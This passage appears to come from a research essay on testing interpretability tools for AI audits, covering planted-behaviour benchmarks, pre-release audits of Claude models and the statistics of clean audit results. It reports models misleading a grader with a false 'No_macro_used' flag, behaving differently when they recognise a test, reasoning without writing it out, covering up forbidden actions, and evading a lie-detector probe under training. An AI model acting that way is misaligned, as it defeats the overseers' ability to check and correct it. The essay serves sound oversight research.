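The experiment has two important limits. The predictor could only read activations, because editing the prompt would have meant running the experiment itself, and editing activations would have been close to doing so. This ruled out steering and ablation, which provide more direct evidence about causes. The researchers also didn't test gradients, which helped most in Pando and measure influence rather than presence. Gradients would be an obvious addition, although they too approximate the effect of an edit.

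The other limit is that predicting the effects of edits is only a proxy for auditing. An auditor with access to the model could make the edit and see what happens. Tools matter most where no simple edit can settle the question, such as whether unstated evaluation awareness affected a decision. The test cases also leave out rare behaviours and those that don't depend on anything in the prompt, because each behaviour had to appear in at least 30% of responses and judges removed claims without a concrete mechanism. The researchers regard their result as negative evidence for the harder cases, which seems fair, but it doesn't rule out that a tool would help there.

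Even if auditors use the tools only to suggest explanations, not to judge them, a language model may be able to suggest the same ones from a description of the behaviour. The team examined four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause, including the model that answered in Russian. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause. The cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time in every case. The test was slightly easy because the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, but testers should still ask a language model to guess before they credit a tool with a hypothesis.

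### Choosing a varied set of tests

A practical rule is to vary every factor known to change the result. With a budget for 24 organisms, a tester could plant each of three behaviours in two base models by four methods: invented documents, example conversations, DPO, and distillation from an organism trained with DPO. If the original training data is available, inserting the behaviour into it is better than ordinary DPO. The tester would learn far more about a tool from this set than from 24 behaviours planted in one model by one method.

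Before the test, the tester should make sure that the model variants built for each behaviour show it equally often, and should compare every model organism with the model it was made from on general knowledge, chat and written reasoning. It is also worth averaging the differences between the two models' activations on random text. If the averaged differences reveal the behaviour, the organism should be classed as easy, and results for the easy group should be reported separately.

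The natural cases should include a few hundred claims of the kind CHIVE produces. If the transcript alone gives 75% accuracy, 200 claims are enough for a 10-point uplift to exceed twice its standard error. The tester can add a few behaviours whose cause a developer later found in the training data, as Anthropic did with the Russian responses, because prompt edits can't supply such cases. The report should give results separately for each training method and for the natural cases, because an overall average can hide large differences. For example, a tool that succeeds on 11 of 12 organisms trained on documents or conversations but only 1 of 12 trained with DPO or by distillation would average 50%.

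## Judging what a test result supports in real oversight

Developers already use interpretability tools on models they are about to release. Nobody has planted a behaviour in these models or recorded a right answer to check the tool's readings against, so the developer has to decide how much weight a reading deserves, even when it shows nothing wrong.

### Internal tools in pre-release audits

The clearest published case comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, early versions of which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA on five transcripts, with switches to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language. The descriptions persistently mentioned the language the model later switched to, well before the model wrote any of it. They almost never mentioned other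 foreign languages, so the NLA wasn't just naming languages at random. The Russian transcript mentioned vodka, but "Russian" appeared in the descriptions before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed vodka to champagne.

From these readings, the researchers predicted and then found the faulty training examples, which paired translated prompts with untranslated responses. The case is persuasive because anyone with access to the data can confirm that the examples exist without trusting the NLA. It doesn't quite prove that the faulty examples caused the switching. To show that, Anthropic would have to retrain the model without them and count the switches again. The NLA may also not have been essential, since older Claude models could often guess the cause from a description of the behaviour.

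Other interpretations are harder to check. When Opus 4.6 ignored the rigged tool that returned 492, some of the NLA's descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded from this that the model was registering the conflict, not planning to deceive. That is plausible, but the same pattern would have appeared if the NLA had missed an earlier plan. The attribution graphs support the account of where 491 came from but provide much less evidence about intent.

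A case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview has a similar weakness. The model had to complete a task without using macros (short commands that stand for longer pieces of code). It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to true. The NLA's descriptions mentioned a grader and presented the variable as a way to mislead it, although the model wrote nothing about a grader or about misleading one. A reviewer can find the macro and the false statement by reading the script, without an interpretability tool. The NLA adds a suggested motive, which the reviewer cannot check directly.

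Anthropic also used the NLA on a fault in which Opus 4.6 kept writing a wrong answer, such as 48, although its own working gave 24 every time. The team already suspected that the model had memorised maths problems with wrong answers. Such a suspicion makes the NLA's descriptions risky to interpret, because they are long enough that a reader can find support for almost any theory, so someone who doesn't know the theory should read them too.

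The same audit used steering to reduce evaluation awareness in nine alignment tests. In six of them, the researchers later found almost no awareness, stated or unstated, even without steering. In the other three, both measures fell steadily as the steering grew stronger. The low readings in the six tests are mildly reassuring, but the NLA has missed awareness that the model stated outright, so a low reading is weak evidence on its own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to include NLA checks for unstated awareness in future audits.

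Anthropic published the macro example in the model's system card, the document that a developer issues with a new model to describe its tests and risks. Its inclusion there does not show that it affected the release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe what the NLA helped to find, but they do not say that any reading delayed, prevented or permitted a release. A system card would be more useful if the developer stated which decision each reading informed and what it would have done without that reading. A modest claim such as "We repaired the training data" is much easier for others to check than "Internal tools found no cause for concern", although the second sounds more important.

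### What a clean audit leaves open

When a tool points to a problem, the auditor can investigate it by other means, but when the tool finds nothing, the auditor has no lead to follow and has to rely on the tool's detection rate.

Suppose the chance that a model has a hidden behaviour is p before the audit, and the audit method finds a share s of such behaviours and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance is:

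p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden behaviour. A method that finds 22% of such behaviours passes 78 of those 100 models, along with all 900 harmless ones. Of the 978 models that pass, 8.0% have a hidden behaviour, barely below the original 10%. A method that finds 87% passes only 13 of the 100, which lowers the share to 1.4% (13 of 913). Both rates are realistic for planted behaviours. In *AuditBench*, all tools averaged about 22% on the hardest group of models, and the best tool reached about 87% on an easy group.

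| Chance before the audit | After a clean audit that finds 22% | After a clean audit that finds 87% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 43.8% | 11.5% |

Nobody knows the right starting figure for a new frontier model, and reasonable people could choose any row of this table. An auditor can avoid the argument by reporting how much a clean result changes the odds, meaning the chance that the behaviour is present divided by the chance that it is absent. If the method flags a share f of harmless models, then:

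odds after = odds before × (1 − s) / (1 − f)

With no false alarms, the multiplier is 0.78 for the weaker method and 0.13 for the stronger one. If the weaker method also flags 22% of harmless models, its multiplier is 1, and a clean audit provides no information. Games in which every model has something to find can't measure the false alarm rate, so they can't establish how informative a clean result is.

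Repeating the audit may help less than it seems to. If ten runs of the weaker method were independent, they would all miss a behaviour about 8% of the time (0.78¹⁰), and ten clean runs would reduce the chance that the model has the behaviour from the original 10% to 0.9%. But a method with the same average might always find the same 22% of behaviours and always miss the rest. Ten clean runs would then provide no more evidence than one, and would reduce the chance only to 8%. Real methods fall somewhere in between. *AuditBench* includes models on which the agent almost always succeeded and others on which it almost never did, so a tester should publish the results for each model. An auditor with money for ten runs would probably do better to divide it among methods that fail for different reasons.

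Strong assurance also requires more test cases than researchers usually have. If finding nothing is to reduce the probability of a hidden behaviour from 10% to 1%, a method without false alarms has to find 91% of hidden behaviours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 32 test behaviours, even if the method found every one. To reduce the probability to 0.1%, the method would have to find just over 99%, and showing that would take more than 330 test behaviours. The 56 models in *AuditBench* share 14 behaviours, so they amount to far fewer than 56 independent cases.

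These calculations assume that the auditor applies the tool to the right material. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, and transcripts in real audits are often longer. Suppose a hidden motive is readable at 1% of a transcript's tokens and an auditor samples 50 tokens at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one token where the motive is readable is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Even if it does, the NLA must describe the motive correctly and the auditor must notice the description.

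### Why detection rates may not carry over

The 22% and 87% figures come from models with planted behaviours, and there are several reasons to expect a different rate on a real model. Narrow fine-tuning can leave traces that a tool picks up, and an agent in an auditing game knows there is something to find. The builders can also plant only behaviours they have thought of, so a detection rate is an average over those behaviours, and the one that matters most in a new model may be unlike any of them.

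The model may also behave differently during the audit. If it recognises a test and doesn't misbehave, the auditor has no activations from the misbehaviour to read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also speculate that some information in a model's activations may be in a form that language models can't put into words. For example, a model with a planted trigger may be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it. An NLA starts as a copy of the model, so it could share this blind spot. They say that it is unclear how much this limits NLAs and that it doesn't seem to have been an obstacle in their audits so far. However, such a failure would be hard to notice in an audit where nobody knew the answer.

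Tests on planted habits could also underestimate how often a tool finds natural ones, because a habit that developed over months of training might involve more of the network and be easier to find. But the direct evidence is discouraging, since activation-reading tools did not help predictors with natural behaviours. If the true detection rate were 5%, a clean audit would reduce a 10% chance that the network has such a habit to only 9.5%.

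Developers could measure this better than outsiders because they have a growing supply of real cases. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, mentions cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Each incident has a log of what the model did. A developer could run its current tools on the models involved, mix in sessions without an incident, and ask people to investigate without telling them which sessions had incidents. There would be too few cases to estimate the detection rate precisely, but the estimate would concern behaviours that nobody had designed for a tool to find.

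### Whether useful tools are enough

Some researchers argue that if a detection rate depends so heavily on the test cases, the only way to show that a model has no dangerous mechanism may be to understand the whole model. Others think this goal is too distant to guide work on today's systems. Barez and colleagues include both views, which they call ambitious and pragmatic interpretability, among six orientations in the field.

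In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued for the pragmatic side. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda, Josh Engels, Arthur Conmy and colleagues, describes the team's shift over the previous year away from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks. The team wants to work directly on problems that matter for the safe development of advanced AI, choose those where interpretability researchers have an advantage, and measure progress by experiment on proxy tasks. These are problems that researchers can test on current models and that stand in for a more important future problem. Nanda's talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, began with Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example.

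This approach suits anyone evaluating a tool, because they can see when the tool fails a task. For example, the team gave SAEs lower priority after SAEs did worse than simple probes. But success on a proxy may not transfer to the real problem, and Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems. A tool that finds 87% of planted behaviours has passed a proxy task, but a release decision depends on a different number, as the calculation above shows.

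The case for full understanding starts with what partial tools can't provide. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says it is overridingly important to work out what models are thinking and how they operate. One of his more unusual reasons is that without this knowledge, people can't judge whether AI systems are sentient and deserve rights. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* says a solution would let developers explain strange behaviour without guessing, switch off the parts of a model that cause deception or cheating, and monitor deployed models continuously with something like a near-perfect brain scan.

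For an auditor, the main attraction of understanding a network completely is that a clean result would be more conclusive. If researchers knew what every part of the network did, alone and in combination, they could argue directly that it contained no mechanism for some behaviour, without estimating how often their method misses one. But they would need to show that their account was complete. Mistaking partial understanding for complete understanding can be dangerous, and Barez and colleagues count such false confidence among the risks of interpretability research. Hyperdimensional also recalls that Chris Olah, one of the field's founders, worried that a large fraction of a network may be unobservable "dark matter".

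### The dispute over whether neurons are already clean

Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that complete understanding of neural networks may be much closer than most researchers think. Cammarata works at Goodfire and helped produce some of the early evidence for superposition, which he now believes he misread. His best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took it as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together. After looking at the images again, he decided the neuron detects V shapes. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its activation, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

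Cammarata's general explanation is that neurons start responding to additional, related things during training. One began by detecting "iy", then learned "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", in which the letters "iy" never appear together. Somebody who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic. He also attributes some of the uninterpretable neurons to older architectures. Almost no neurons in the image model's last layer were interpretable at first, but he found that at least 99% were after later improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data.

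For language models, his main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which examined the positive and negative sides, or "poles", of each neuron's output. Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. If this is right, auditors could study a model's own neurons instead of training an SAE whose features change with the random seed. The blog thezvi also describes his argument that it may be easier to map the whole network first than to search for a vague concept such as deception. Deception may turn out to be many smaller mechanisms, each easier to identify once its neighbours have been identified.

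The percentages depend on judgement. Cammarata says they vary with how far one looks into weak activations and with what counts as one thing. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. Cammarata warns against treating the score as precise and calls the essay a working hypothesis, with a more technical paper to follow. The comparison with earlier work is also looser than the headlines suggested. In 2023, his project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, and thezvi points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. For a closer comparison, the Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL itself. The sampling error on that figure is only about 2 percentage points, so nearly all the uncertainty comes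 from who decides what counts as "one main meaning" and how they decide it.

Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks Cammarata is too loose about what counts as a neuron with a single meaning, and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. More importantly for oversight, he doubts that researchers can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does, even if they can make sense of part of it. As the Hindustan Times recounts his objection, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active alongside a neuron for socks.

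The example is a joke, but the arithmetic supports its point. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs, and a mechanism can involve many more than two neurons. Even labelling every neuron correctly would leave most of these combinations unexamined. Cammarata has a partial answer. He also studies circuits, the connections through which neurons affect one another, and argues that each explanation limits what neighbouring neurons can mean. Nobody has yet shown that this works well enough to rule out a dangerous combination in a frontier model. The 2% to 4% that remains unexplained could also matter, since a rare behaviour might depend on the neurons that are hardest to label.

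An auditor doesn't have to settle the dispute before testing the labels. A label on a neuron needs the same checks as a label on an SAE feature, including weak activations, near misses and edits. In one of Cammarata's own examples, his tool reported that a neuron for the Titanic had unrelated functions, because the tool looked only at the text before each token. On closer inspection, the neuron was often predicting "boat" as the next word. Cammarata rightly presents this as an apparent mixture that turned out to make sense, but the tool's first description of the neuron was still wrong.

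### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team was long the main group pursuing the ambitious approach. Lindsey writes in the update of 3 December 2026 that the team had focused primarily on understanding networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now focuses on monitoring misalignment that models don't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviours to their causes, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

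One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to their thinking. Lindsey cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that there are more real incidents to investigate, and investigators often need to know what the model was thinking when it acted or which details of the situation influenced it.

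These are good reasons to want white-box monitoring, but they are not evidence that it works. If a model's written reasoning becomes less informative, auditors will depend more on internal tools and have fewer independent ways to check them. The two tasks Anthropic has chosen also differ in how easily anyone can verify the results. An investigator who traces a known incident to its cause can test the explanation by changing the prompt or the training data. A monitor for unstated misalignment will mostly find nothing, and its users, like an auditor with a clean result, will have trouble telling whether there was nothing to find or the monitor missed it.

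### When developers train against a tool

Any detection rate can become out of date if the developer trains the model against the tool. If training penalises the model whenever a probe signals deception, the model can reduce the penalty by deceiving less or by deceiving in a way the probe doesn't register. The probe's score falls in both cases, so it no longer shows which one happened. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* reports both outcomes. If a method's detection rate fell from 87% to 22% in this way, the chance of a hidden behaviour after a clean audit would be 8.0%, but the developer would still believe it was 1.4%.

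Selection can have a milder effect of the same kind. A developer who trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest deception score has selected partly for low deception and partly for deception the probe misses. Repairing faulty data after a reading, as in the Russian case, puts much less pressure on the tool because training never rewards the model for a better reading. The pressure increases if the developer keeps making changes until the worrying reading goes away.

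Developers may decide that training against a tool is worthwhile because it might also remove real misbehaviour. If they do, they should keep at least one other tool out of both training and selection, and measure the behaviour directly, using evidence such as logs. An audit report should state which tools influenced training, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the published detection rate still applies.

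### A reporting checklist

A report on a test of an interpretability tool can cover the essentials in six entries. The right-hand column shows these entries for the language-switching case.

| Entry | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The exact claim, and a result that would have refuted it | Before switching language, the model represented the user as a speaker of that language. Frequent mentions of unrelated languages would have counted against this |
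| Access | What the testers could read, edit and rerun, and on which version of the model | Anthropic's own staff had the activations and training data of early versions |
| Controls | Other explanations, and the comparisons that tested them | Mentions of other languages stayed near zero, and the switch survived the removal of "vodka". Transcripts without a switch would be a useful addition |
| Failures | How often the tool missed something, misled the testers or gave no usable result | NLAs invent details. Five transcripts, all with a switch, are too few to estimate an error rate |
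| Who chose the cases | Who picked the prompts, layer, settings and excerpts, and whether they had seen the results | The researchers who built the tool |
| Decision | The decision that the result may inform, and any that it may not | Whether to search for and repair faulty training data, but not whether the model is free of other hidden problems |
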